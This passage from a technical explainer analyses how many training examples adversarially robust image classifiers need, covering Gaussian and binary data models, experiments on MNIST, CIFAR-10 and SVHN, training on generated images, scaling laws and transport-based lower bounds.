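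Let the adversary move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to a√d, where a is between 0 and 1. The class mean has a length of about √d, so a is the fraction of that length that the adversary can cancel. As before, the adversary can make the two classes identical from the learner's point of view if m is within the budget. Each coordinate of m has variance n/(σ² + n), so the length of m is close to √(dn/(σ² + n)). This is less than a√d when

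**n < a²σ²/(1 − a²).**

With fewer examples than this, every learner has an average robust error of about one half or more.

The sample-mean classifier starts to succeed at the same point. Its weights are proportional to m, and a Euclidean attack lowers the score by a√d‖w‖₂, so its robust error is about

Q( (√d/σ)·(√(n/(σ² + n)) − a) ).

This falls below one half when n exceeds a²σ²/(1 − a²). For small a, that requires about a²σ² examples, which again grows like √d when σ is of order d^(1/4). There is no logarithm because the adversary now has to cancel the length of m, not its largest coordinate, and the length hardly varies between training sets, typically by less than 1% at d = 10,000.

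In the worked example with d = 10,000 and σ = 5, the crossing for a budget of a = 0.5 is at 8.3 examples, and reaching 1% robust error takes 16. At d = 1,000,000 and σ² = 250, the crossing is at 83 examples and 1% robust error takes 102. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy in both cases. With an L-infinity budget of ε = 0.5, 1% robust error took 10 and 60 examples, respectively. The Euclidean adversary is harder to resist because a ball of radius 0.5√d contains the box of L-infinity perturbations with ε = 0.5.

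A short Euclidean budget produces no gap. If σ = d^(1/4), then a²σ² exceeds one only when the budget's Euclidean length, a√d, exceeds d^(1/4). At d = 10,000 this threshold is 10, and the class mean has length 100. A Euclidean budget of 0.5 would shift the score by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, whereas an L-infinity budget of 0.5 allows perturbations of Euclidean length up to 50. The gap comes from allowing perturbations comparable in length to the class mean, and an L-infinity limit is one way to allow them.

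The same reasoning works for any Lp norm with finite p. If the budget is a fraction a of the norm of θ, the adversary can cancel m as long as there are no more than about a²σ² training examples, whatever p is. For p = ∞, a fixed ε is a fraction of about ε/√(2 ln d) of the norm of θ, which shrinks as d grows. Substituting this for a changes the limit to about ε²σ²/(2 ln d), which again includes the logarithm.

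### What the learner knows in advance

Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm could avoid their lower bound by working well for the values of θ that occur in real datasets and badly for most others. Such an algorithm would need prior information about θ, either stated explicitly or built into its design. Convolutional and pooling layers, which adapt neural networks to images, already contain some. The usual advice is to add little more, but Schmidt and colleagues suggest that "adding more prior information could help to learn more robust classifiers".

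How much prior information is enough? Suppose, in the worked example with d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, that every coordinate of θ is +1 or −1. Suppose also that the learner has a list of 10³⁰ randomly chosen sign patterns, one of which is θ. After one labelled example, it can pick the pattern closest to yx. A typical wrong pattern disagrees with θ in half of the coordinates and lies at a distance of about 141. To be picked, it needs the noise to carry yx more than halfway towards it, which is 14 standard deviations. Even with 10³⁰ wrong patterns, the chance that any of them wins is below one in a trillion. The learner then knows θ exactly, and its robust error is Q(10), or practically zero. (This is a calculation, not a published result.)

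A list of 10³⁰ patterns contains only a tiny fraction of the 2^10,000 possible ones, which number more than 10^3,000. Without the list, the sample-mean classifier trained on the same example has a robust error above 99.9%. One example gives a learner far too little information to get each of 10,000 signs right separately, but plenty to choose among a limited number of complete patterns.

Sparsity, where most coordinates of θ are zero, is a more realistic kind of structure. Theorem 6 of *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* concerns a learner that doesn't know which coordinates matter but has unlabelled inputs from a related problem in which the same coordinates matter. For example, eyes, ears and shape help distinguish both cat breeds and dog breeds, though with different weights. The learner uses the unlabelled inputs to find the relevant coordinates, discards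 the rest, and averages the labelled examples as before. If k coordinates are relevant and each stands out clearly enough in the related problem, then of order ε²√k·log d labelled examples are enough for a robust error close to 0.1%, which replaces √d with √k apart from the logarithm.

A direct calculation shows why discarding coordinates helps so much. The values d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5 are the same as before, but θ now has 100 coordinates equal to 10 and 9,900 equal to zero, so its length is still 100. The table describes the sample-mean classifier after one labelled example.

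| Coordinates used | Average score | Adversary can subtract | Standard deviation | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,300 | 2,550 | above 99.9% |
| The 100 relevant ones | 10,000 | 500 | 560 | practically 0 |

Noisy weights on irrelevant coordinates cause almost all of the damage. A learner that knows which coordinates to keep needs only one labelled example here, because each of those coordinates is large compared with the budget.

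Unlabelled inputs can also supply most of the missing information when θ has no special structure. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) restates this result for on the order of √d unlabelled points. Carmon and colleagues report that if only a fraction α of the inputs come from the two clouds and the rest are pure noise, the method of guessed labels needs about 1/α² times as many inputs in total.

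### Binary data

Schmidt and colleagues also study a model in which every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1. They chose it because most pixels in MNIST images are almost fully black or white, and they later tested its main prediction on MNIST.

In this Bernoulli model, θ is a vector of d signs. The label y is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each coordinate of the input independently equals yθ_i with probability ½ + b and −yθ_i with probability ½ − b (b is τ in the paper). When b is small, a single coordinate gives little information about the label.

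For d = 10,000 and b = 0.1, each coordinate has the correct sign 60% of the time, so its mean is ±0.2 and its standard deviation is about 0.98. Dividing by 0.2 gives a mean of ±1 and noise of about 4.9, nearly the same as in the worked Gaussian example. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 in this model therefore corresponds to 0.5 in the Gaussian example.

Ordinary learning is about as easy here as in the Gaussian model. By Theorem 8, the rule w = yx, learned from one example, has a standard error of at most 1% with high probability if b is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). The detailed version requires b ≥ (ln(1/β)/(2d))^(1/4) for a target error β, or b ≥ 0.123 for β = 1% and d = 10,000. This condition is again sufficient but not necessary. At b = 0.1, the learned weights agree with θ in about 6,000 coordinates, and the score of a new input averages 400 with a standard deviation of 98, which gives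 a standard error of about 0.002%.

Linear rules are as fragile as before. All 10,000 weights have size one, so an adversary with budget ε can subtract 10,000ε from the score. A budget of 0.04 cancels the average score of 400, and at ε = 0.1 the robust error is almost 100%. By calculation, a linear rule needs ten examples to bring the robust error below 1% at ε = 0.1, the same number as in the corresponding Gaussian case.

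Theorem 9 extends this to every method of learning a linear rule. If θ is a random sign vector, b = c₁d^(−1/4) and ε < 3b, the average robust error is at least ½ − γ whenever

n ≤ c₂·ε²γ²d/log(d/γ),

for any γ between 0 and ½. The bound appears to grow like d instead of √d, but ε has to shrink along with b. Since ε² is at most of order 1/√d, the number of examples is at most of order √d/log d. The restriction on ε costs little, because larger budgets defeat linear rules even when θ is known. The average score of any linear rule is at most 2b‖w‖₁, and the adversary can subtract ε‖w‖₁. Schmidt and colleagues prove that for ε above 3b every linear rule has a robust error of at least 1/6.

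The proof starts from the fact that the examples reveal little about the sign of each coordinate of θ. With b = 0.1, one example changes the odds on a sign from even to 3 to 2, so the average value of θ_i given the data is ±0.2. For any weights w the learner chooses, the expected score is then at most 0.2 × 0.2 × ‖w‖₁ = 0.04‖w‖₁, which the adversary can cancel with a budget of 0.04. This limit rises slowly with more examples. The constants in the published proof are very loose. With b = ε = d^(−1/4) and γ = 0.1, the theorem rules out learning from a single example only once d reaches about 3 × 10¹⁴.

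Unlike the Gaussian lower bound, Theorem 9 covers only linear rules, so it doesn't apply to a classifier with a simple nonlinear step. Suppose the classifier first rounds each coordinate to +1 if it is zero or more and to −1 otherwise. Every original coordinate is +1 or −1, so a change smaller than 1 can't alter its sign. Rounding therefore restores the original input, and the robust error equals the standard error. By Theorem 10, if b is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one labelled example is enough, with high probability, for a robust error of at most 1% at any ε < 1. In the example above, the error stays at 0.002% at ε = 0.99, whereas linear rules fail at ε of about 0.2. At ε = 1 the adversary can set every coordinate to zero, so no classifier does better than guessing.

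θ is just as uncertain here as in the Gaussian model. After one example, the learner's estimate still has 40% of the signs wrong. This uncertainty produces a gap only if the adversary can also change a new input in a way that the classifier can't undo.

Rounding doesn't help with Gaussian data, because many coordinates lie close to zero. In the worked Gaussian example, about 780 of the 10,000 coordinates of a new input are within 0.5 of zero. About half of them support the correct label, and the adversary can flip all of those. If the learner rounds both its training example and the new input, the score averages about 250, but the flips lower it by about 780. The 2018 lower bound already rules out this kind of fix in high dimension.

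The gap depends on whether inputs are rounded before or after the attack. If all coordinates of θ are ±1, rounding a Gaussian input before the attack produces exactly the Bernoulli model, with b ≈ 0.08 for σ = 5. A classifier learned from one example then has an error of about 0.6% on ordinary inputs, compared with 0.004% without rounding, but attacks with ε below 1 no longer increase this error. The binary data therefore contain less information about the label, but a robust classifier is much easier to learn from them.

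*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* extends the Gaussian lower bound to inputs made by passing Gaussian vectors through a function, as many image generators do. The extension requires the function to be Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. Rounding to ±1 violates this condition because an arbitrarily small change near zero can make the output jump by 2.

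## Do learning curves on image datasets show the gap?

Schmidt and colleagues also looked for the gap in real images. They trained neural networks on subsets of three datasets and plotted learning curves of test accuracy against the number of training images. Robust accuracy lagged behind ordinary accuracy on all three. This agrees with the direction of their theorem, but the curves can't be used to test the √d growth because the dimension d is fixed within each dataset.

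### Overfitting under attack

The experiments started from overfitting, where a classifier does much better on its training examples than on new ones. They used adversarial training, which attacks each image during training and teaches the network to label the altered copy correctly. A wide residual network, a convolutional network with many channels per layer, learned to withstand attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Its accuracy under attack was only 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on the training images, although it labelled about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly. (The preprint calls the 87% an error rate, which the published version corrects.) At the time, 47% was the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a convolutional network reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with similar results on training and test images.

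The two-Gaussian model shows the same pattern as CIFAR-10 when examples are scarce. In the worked example with d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, take the rule learned from one example and apply it to that same example. The weights contain exactly the noise of the input, so the noise adds up instead of cancelling, and the score is about 260,000. The adversary can subtract only 20,300, so the training example is safe. New examples, with an average score of about 10,000, are not. With ten training examples, each of them scores about 35,000 and the adversary can subtract 7,500, so the rule is now robust on training and new examples alike. (These scores are calculated, not taken from a paper.)

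Schmidt and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10 may not be large enough to train a standard convolutional network robustly. That would explain the overfitting, but the overfitting doesn't prove that the images contain too little information, since another training method might learn more from them.

### Training on part of a dataset

The learning curves use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of digits cut from photographs of house numbers. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, about ten times as many as either of the others. Each curve uses random, class-balanced subsets of the training images. Each larger subset contains the smaller ones, so a difference between two points on a curve can't come from replacing one set of images with another.

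Schmidt and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. PGD starts from a random perturbation. At each step, it moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the network's loss and pulls back any value that has left the budget. They ran 20 steps when training on MNIST, 10 when training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 20 in every test. The test budgets were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 255, they were 2, 4 and 8 on CIFAR-10 and 1, 2 and 4 on SVHN.

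Each plotted point is the best test accuracy for one subset size and test budget, over all the training budgets and network sizes tried. The best ordinary accuracy usually came from a network trained without attacks, and the best robust accuracy almost always came from one trained with the largest budget, so the curves in one plot mostly describe different networks. This is appropriate for comparing sample complexities, but choosing networks by their test accuracy makes every point slightly too high.

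On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching it without an attack. On SVHN, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. The paper plots these results but doesn't print the values.

The first finding is partly true by definition. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so if both curves rise, the robust one can't reach a given level first. It may also never reach that level for reasons unrelated to the number of images, such as a perturbation budget so large that even the best possible classifier would make many mistakes.

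The SVHN result is better evidence because it compares each curve with its own maximum. In the worked example, likewise, ordinary accuracy levels off after one example and robust accuracy after about ten. But the level at which a curve flattens also depends on the network. On SVHN, Schmidt and colleagues needed a larger network to do well against the larger perturbations, and a still larger one might have changed the robust curve again.

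The true robust accuracy may also be lower than the plotted one, because the PGD attack does not necessarily find the most harmful perturbations. The size of this error may differ between networks.

In the two-Gaussian model, doubling the budget roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. The budgets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN double from one curve to the next, so the same experiments could easily have tested this prediction at any fixed accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues didn't fit such a relation.

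### A thresholding layer

If rounding removes the gap in the binary model, a similar step should reduce the number of images a network needs on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly binary, but not on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with a fixed one that turns each pixel value x into two numbers,

max(x − c, 0) and max(1 − x − c, 0).

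The constant c was 0.1 for networks trained without attacks and equal to the training budget for the others. The preprint gives a different formula for the second number. With c = 0.1, raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.1 leaves the first number at zero, and lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.9 leaves the second at zero. In both cases the other number still changes a little, so the layer removes less of the change than full rounding would. Because at least one of the two numbers varies at every pixel value, PGD still has the gradient it needs to find an attack.

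With this layer, networks reached good robust accuracy on MNIST with far fewer training images. At a budget of 0.1, they nearly matched the best robustness known at the time, even without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

The original network could have learned the layer's filters itself, and earlier work had found that adversarially trained MNIST networks do learn them. Building them in gives the network prior information, so it doesn't have to learn them. The experiment supports the theory better than the learning curves do, because the binary model predicted an improvement on one dataset and gave no reason to expect one on the other. However, it supports only the claim that the gap depends on the data, and is not evidence for the √d lower bound for Gaussian inputs.

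### What a test of √d would require

MNIST images have 784 pixel values each, and CIFAR-10 and SVHN images have 3,072. Going from MNIST to CIFAR-10 roughly doubles √d, but it also changes the subject of the pictures, the noise and the perturbation budget. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have the same dimension but different learning curves.

A proper test would vary the resolution of the pictures without changing their content. A calculation for the sample-mean classifier in the two-Gaussian model shows that the result would still depend on how the extra pixels arise.

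- If each coordinate is copied four times, the signal, the noise in the score and the adversary's effect all grow by the same factor. Neither ordinary nor robust accuracy needs more examples than before.
- If the new coordinates have the same mean and independent noise of the same size, the robust requirement again stays the same, because it depends on ε²σ². The ordinary requirement, about σ⁴/d, falls to a quarter, until it reaches one example.
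- If the noise also grows, with σ proportional to d^(1/4), the ordinary requirement stays the same and the robust one doubles.

The 2018 theorem describes only the third case. Photographing the same objects at a higher resolution could widen the gap between the number of images needed for ordinary accuracy and the number needed for robust accuracy, even if robustness needs no more images than before. To observe the √d growth, an experimenter would also have to make each pixel less informative as the resolution increases, so that ordinary accuracy stays equally difficult.

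### Fifty million generated images

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen well above 47% since 2018, and a large part of the increase comes from training on generated images. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with a budget of 8/255. In April 2026, its top entry had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. Another entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but stronger attacks reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

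The top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), used 300 million distinct generated images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, used only 50 million and gives a self-reported 74.97% under AutoAttack. Their network was a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions. They trained it for 10,000 epochs. If an epoch is the usual 50,000 images, that makes about 500 million in total, so training used most of the 50 million several times. The same design trained for 2,000 epochs reached 72.17%.

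To measure how much the generated images contributed, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of generated and original images. They tested robust accuracy with 40 steps of PGD, a somewhat weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images in training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
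| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Training took equally long in every row, so the improvement comes from the added images, not extra training steps. The first 10% of generated images adds almost six points of robust accuracy, while going from 50% to 90% adds only 2.5. Robust accuracy in the top row may be lower than necessary, because the network saw each original image about 1,000 times and Wu and colleagues didn't stop training early to limit overfitting. Ordinary accuracy rose by about 17 points, as much as robust accuracy, so the table doesn't show that only robustness benefits. However, all these networks were adversarially trained, and a network trained without attacks can reach high ordinary accuracy by training on the original images alone.

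The generated images don't count as additional examples in the sense of the 2018 theorem. The generator behind Wu and colleagues' images was trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so training the generator, drawing images from it and training a classifier on them is together one algorithm with 50,000 examples. RobustBench likewise lists its top entry as using no extra data.

In the two-Gaussian model, a simple generator of this kind would not improve robustness. If a learner fits a Gaussian centred on a single labelled example and draws a million new inputs from it, their average is almost exactly the original example, so the sample-mean classifier keeps almost the same weights.

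On CIFAR-10, the same step raises robust accuracy by many points. The original 50,000 images therefore contained enough information for about 75% robust accuracy, and the 47% reached in 2018 was not a limit set by the data. The step may help here because an image generator's design includes useful assumptions about pictures, whereas the Gaussian fit adds no information beyond the sample mean. The result is consistent with the cautious conclusion of 2018, which concerned standard convolutional networks trained in the usual way. But it shows that the learning curve of a particular training method can't be used to infer an information limit.

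### How the curve flattens

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the shape of the curve at much larger scale. They trained eight sizes of convolutional network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula for the test loss L, which combines the loss on unaltered and attacked images. With p for the number of parameters and n for the number of images, one version is

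L = E + A/p^α + B/n^β,

where E, A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. More images reduce only the last term, so the curve for any one network flattens at a level set by its size. A larger network has a lower floor but can't go below E. For a given amount of computation, the best choice is to increase parameters and images at about the same rate. At the computing cost of the previous record, a network with 79 million parameters and more images beat one with 267 million parameters by about one point.

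The quality of the generated images affects both B and E. Bartoldson and colleagues varied it by running a generator for fewer steps, which moved the images' statistics further from those of real images. With poorer images, the loss was higher and additional images helped less.

These curves rise much more gradually than the one in the worked two-Gaussian example, where robust accuracy climbs from below 1% to above 99% between two and ten examples. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose only a few points as the number of generated images grew from 50 million to several hundred million, and larger networks and more efficient training accounted for part of that gain. The fitted curve also mixes the effect of more images with the effect of longer training, because each network trained on nearly every image only once.

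Extending the formula to unlimited computation gives a robust accuracy of about 90%. To see why it falls short of 100%, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images their best network got wrong. Assuming that people would label the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46%. The team classed 727 of the images as invalid, because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something that looked like another class. A study with three people gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling, and the formula has to be extrapolated a long way to reach it. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations by the same formula, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. Still, if some attacked images no longer show their labelled object, part of the gap between robust and ordinary accuracy will remain however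 many images a network trains on.

### Datasets of up to 22 billion images

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing image classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks covered photographs with geometric patterns, inserted objects into them, added noise and blur, or replaced them with drawings and paintings of the same subjects. They had no L-infinity budget and didn't use the networks' gradients. The paper measured the attack success rate, which is the share of a network's correctly classified images that it gets wrong after the attack.

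Averaged over the six kinds of attack, the fitted success rate was

55.53 − 3.16·log₁₀(number of training images),

in percent. Each tenfold increase in data thus goes with a fall of about three points. Over the whole range, the fitted rate falls from about 36% to 23%, although the largest training set has some 18,000 times as many images as the smallest.

Data accounts for only part of even this slow decline. The networks with more training images also tended to be larger (correlation 0.59), and a tenfold increase in network size went with a fall of about 13 points. Individual networks are often far from the fitted line. DINOv2-G, which was trained on a carefully selected collection of images, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP networks came close to it but had about 155 times as much training data.

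## How closely do the model's constants and assumptions match real images?

Schmidt and colleagues concede that their two data models are "clearly much simpler than the image datasets", but they regard this as a strength. If classifiers are fragile even on two Gaussian clouds, it should be no surprise that neural networks are fragile too. That argument works even if photographs look nothing like Gaussian clouds. Forecasting how many images a particular dataset needs would require the model to match the data much more closely.

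### The 2018 constants at the size of an image

Corollary 22, the upper bound, requires σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32. Setting σ to this limit in the lower bound as well, ε²σ²/(8 ln d), turns it into ε²√d/(8192 ln d), because 8 × 32² = 8192. The number of examples n that robustness requires then satisfies

**1/(8192 ln d) ≤ n/(ε²√d) ≤ 64.**

The two ends differ by a factor of about 4 million at the dimension of CIFAR-10. The table gives bounds calculated from the published formulas for ε = 1/4, the largest budget that Corollary 22 allows. Its last column comes from Theorem 21, the more detailed result behind that corollary.

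| Input | d | σ | Lower bound on n | Upper bound on n | Budget that one example withstands (Theorem 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.17 | 0.00003 | 112 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.00005 | 222 | 0.33 |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.62 | 0.0002 | 1,552 | 0.22 |
| (no such images) | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 62.5 | 1 | 16 million | 0.004 |

The lower bound stays below one example until d is about 1.6 × 10¹³. A square colour image with that many values would be about 2.3 million pixels wide.

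The upper bound is as loose here as it was at d = 10,000. For CIFAR-10's dimension, Corollary 22 gives a bound of 222 examples, but Theorem 21 guarantees a robust error of at most 1% from one. For the 224-pixel image, Theorem 21 does not quite cover ε = 1/4, but a direct calculation shows that the adversary can remove at most 30% of the average score of a classifier trained on one example. Whenever d is below 32⁴, or about a million, σ is below 1 and the adversary can remove at most 36% of the score after one example. At this noise level, the model therefore has no gap for images of ordinary size.

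In the exact calculation at d = 3,072 with the larger noise, robust accuracy required four examples and ordinary accuracy required one. The 2018 lower bound for the same setting is only 0.02 examples. The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with d and can't be used to predict that number for a single dataset.

### A realistic number of examples for ordinary accuracy

Image classifiers normally need more than one labelled example to learn CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues' version of the model allows for this, because ordinary accuracy takes about n₀ examples. Robust accuracy takes about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, up to a constant. There seems to be no published value of n₀ for CIFAR-10, but this multiple is easy to calculate for a range of possible values.

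| n₀ | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 14 | 55 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so an n₀ in the hundreds or thousands seems plausible for telling two classes apart. With n₀ = 1,000, the ratio exceeds one only when ε is above 0.75. When the ratio is below one, noise in the learned weights doesn't cause a gap, and the sample-mean classifier needs at most a few times as many examples for robustness, provided that ε is well below the class mean.

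The proven lower bound is weaker still, because it divides this ratio by 8 ln d, which is 64 for CIFAR-10. The largest entry in the table is 55, so at this dimension the bound does not exceed the ordinary requirement for any n₀ ≥ 1 and ε ≤ 1.

So the model predicts little or no gap for CIFAR-10, but the learning curves show that robust accuracy takes many more images than standard accuracy. Either the images differ from two spherical Gaussians in a way that widens the gap, or the networks' gap has some cause other than noisy estimates of the class means.

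### What 8/255 means in the model

In the model, ε is relative to a typical coordinate of θ, where θ is half the difference between the two class means. To convert the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, one would average the images in each class, halve the difference between the averages at every pixel, and divide 8/255 by the result. If two class averages differ by 16/255 at some pixel, the adversary has just enough budget to close the difference by moving each class 8/255 toward the other. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for CIFAR-10, so the literature doesn't establish whether the budget corresponds to an ε of 0.1 or of 2.

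To illustrate what such a measurement would imply, suppose two class means differ by 0.1 at every pixel, and pixel values within a class have a standard deviation of 0.25 (both numbers are invented). In the model's units, this gives σ = 5 and ε = 0.63. If the noise were spherical, one labelled picture would be enough to reach an ordinary error of about 1.5%. Real classes such as cats and horses are far harder to tell apart, and the assumption of spherical noise is a likely reason for the mismatch.

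### Correlated pixels

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the noise in an image doesn't cancel the way independent noise does. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) plots the power spectrum of CIFAR-10, which splits the variation in the images into patterns from coarse (low-frequency) to fine (high-frequency). The coarse patterns have much more power than the fine ones, whereas spherical noise would have equal power at all frequencies.

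The same structure appears in the eigenvalues of the pixel covariance, which give the variance along each independent pattern of variation. *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets* (2023) describes about ten large eigenvalues, followed by many that fall as a power of their rank. For CIFAR-10, *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) fits a power of −1.35 between ranks 11 and 200, so the variance drops about fiftyfold over that range. The variances of single pixels don't show this structure. According to *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026), they are similar across the whole image in collections of faces and general photographs, even though the eigenvalues fall steeply.

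If the eigenvalues fell as rank to the power −1.35 at every rank, the noise in a CIFAR-10 image would average out about as well as noise in eight independent coordinates, not 3,072. The figure of eight is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. The leading eigenvalues are larger than this power law gives, which would lower the figure further.

Suppose that θ in the invented example has no special relation to the noise patterns. The sample-mean classifier then needs about 74 examples for an ordinary error of 16%, compared with fewer than one under spherical noise. The correlations help the adversary much less, because the average L1 norm of the weights depends only on the noise in single pixels. With 74 examples, the weights are already fairly accurate pixel by pixel. The attack still removes 63% of the class mean, so robust learning needs about seven times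 as many examples (1/0.37²).

That factor of seven comes from the signal that the adversary removes even from a learner with perfect weights. It has a different source from the gap in the 2018 theorem, and it doesn't grow like √d. These figures are for the sample-mean classifier only. A learner that also estimated the covariance could avoid the noisiest patterns and would need fewer examples for ordinary accuracy, so its ratio might be larger.

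The direction of the class mean matters too. If θ lay entirely along the noisiest pattern, every rule would have an ordinary error of at least 36% in this example, even with unlimited data. Coarse differences in brightness and colour lie along such noisy patterns. Networks that label images far more accurately than the class averages allow must be using information beyond those averages.

### More than one cloud per class

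In the two-Gaussian model, only the class means carry information about the label. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes networks that were trained on imitations of CIFAR-10 and tested on the real images. Each imitation keeps only part of the images' statistics. One draws each class from a spherical Gaussian with the correct mean, another also matches each class's covariance, and more elaborate ones use image generators. The networks learned the simpler statistics first and the more complex ones later, so a Gaussian per class describes an early stage of learning better than a finished classifier.

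The number of pixel values may also be the wrong d. In the model, noise spreads a class in all d directions, whereas images may vary in far fewer. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe its variation locally. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) rescaled MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to the same 3,072 values per image. The estimates still differed, and MNIST's was lower than SVHN's or CIFAR-10's.

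The same paper measured how many examples a learner needs to separate pairs of classes. Intrinsic dimension only partly explained the results. The results for SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer than their intrinsic dimensions suggested, and some curves crossed when there were few examples. Replacing d with the intrinsic dimension in the √d formula would therefore be a guess, and for a small intrinsic dimension the formula would predict almost no gap.

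### Can the adversary make real images identical?

The transport bound, which pairs opposite-class examples that the adversary can make identical, also applies to images. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* takes 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, CIFAR-10 (cats and horses) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). For each budget, the pairing gives the smallest robust error any rule can have on each dataset's 4,000 images.

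Under L-infinity attacks this minimum is almost always zero. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST it becomes positive only at a budget of 0.5, where the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 it stays at zero up to a budget of 0.2, more than six times 8/255.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measures the L-infinity distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label, and also finds that the images are well separated, apart from a handful of very noisy examples. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 is 0.212, while a budget of 8/255 can perturb both images to the same point only if they are within 0.063 of each other. In MNIST the smallest distance is 0.737, and the usual budget is 0.1.

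L-infinity distance can overstate how far apart two classes are, because a single very different pixel is enough to make it large. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) makes this objection and uses Euclidean distance instead. Across altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger Euclidean separation between classes usually went with higher robust accuracy.

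Bhagoji and his co-authors also ran the transport calculation for Euclidean budgets, where the bounds are more informative. They compared these bounds with the errors of networks trained on perturbed images and attacked with PGD. Without an attack, the networks distinguished the two classes with 99.9% accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10. Under attack, they made more errors than the bound requires, and the difference grew with the budget. Training no longer converged at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

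For CIFAR-10, this failure begins before the adversary can make many images identical. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest Euclidean distance of 3.61 between images of different classes in a 10,000-image subset, so the adversary needs a budget of about 1.8 to make even the closest pair identical. A lack of data can't explain the shortfall, because the networks and the bound used the same images, and some rule labels those images robustly even though the training method didn't find it.

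### Why a bound on a sample leaves the question open

A minimum error of zero on 4,000 images doesn't mean a robust classifier exists for all cats and horses. The rule that reaches the minimum may depend on which images are in the sample. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) constructs such a rule, a two-layer network that imitates a nearest-neighbour classifier by using one hidden unit per training image and giving each input the label of the closest image. If the classes are separated, the network has perfect robust accuracy on the training images, even if it fails on new ones.

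The minimum robust error on a random sample is, on average, no larger than the minimum on the whole population. The best rule for the population has the same average robust error on the sample as on the population, and a rule chosen for that sample can only match or beat it. A clearly positive sample bound is therefore evidence that robust classification is hard, but a bound of zero is little evidence either way.

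The two-Gaussian model gives an extreme example. With d = 10,000, σ = 5, θ = (1, …, 1) and a budget of ε = 1, no rule has a robust error below one half, as noted earlier. But the transport bound calculated from 2,000 examples per class is zero, because no two examples from opposite classes will be confusable. To be confusable, they must differ by at most 2 in every coordinate. The probability of this is 21% for any one coordinate and below 10^(−6,000) for all 10,000, and the sample contains only four million opposite pairs. The calculated budget at which the first confusable pair would appear is about 11 or 12.

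The smallest distance between classes shrinks slowly as the sample grows. In the 10,000-image subset of CIFAR-10 mentioned above, it was 0.27 in L-infinity distance after duplicates and corrupted images were removed. In the full training set it is 0.212. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* acknowledges that its measurements can't determine the underlying distribution. It also reports that test images are far from training images of other classes, at least 0.220 away in CIFAR-10. But a test image can be far from every training image, including those of its own class, as in the Gaussian example.

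### Do learned features fit better?

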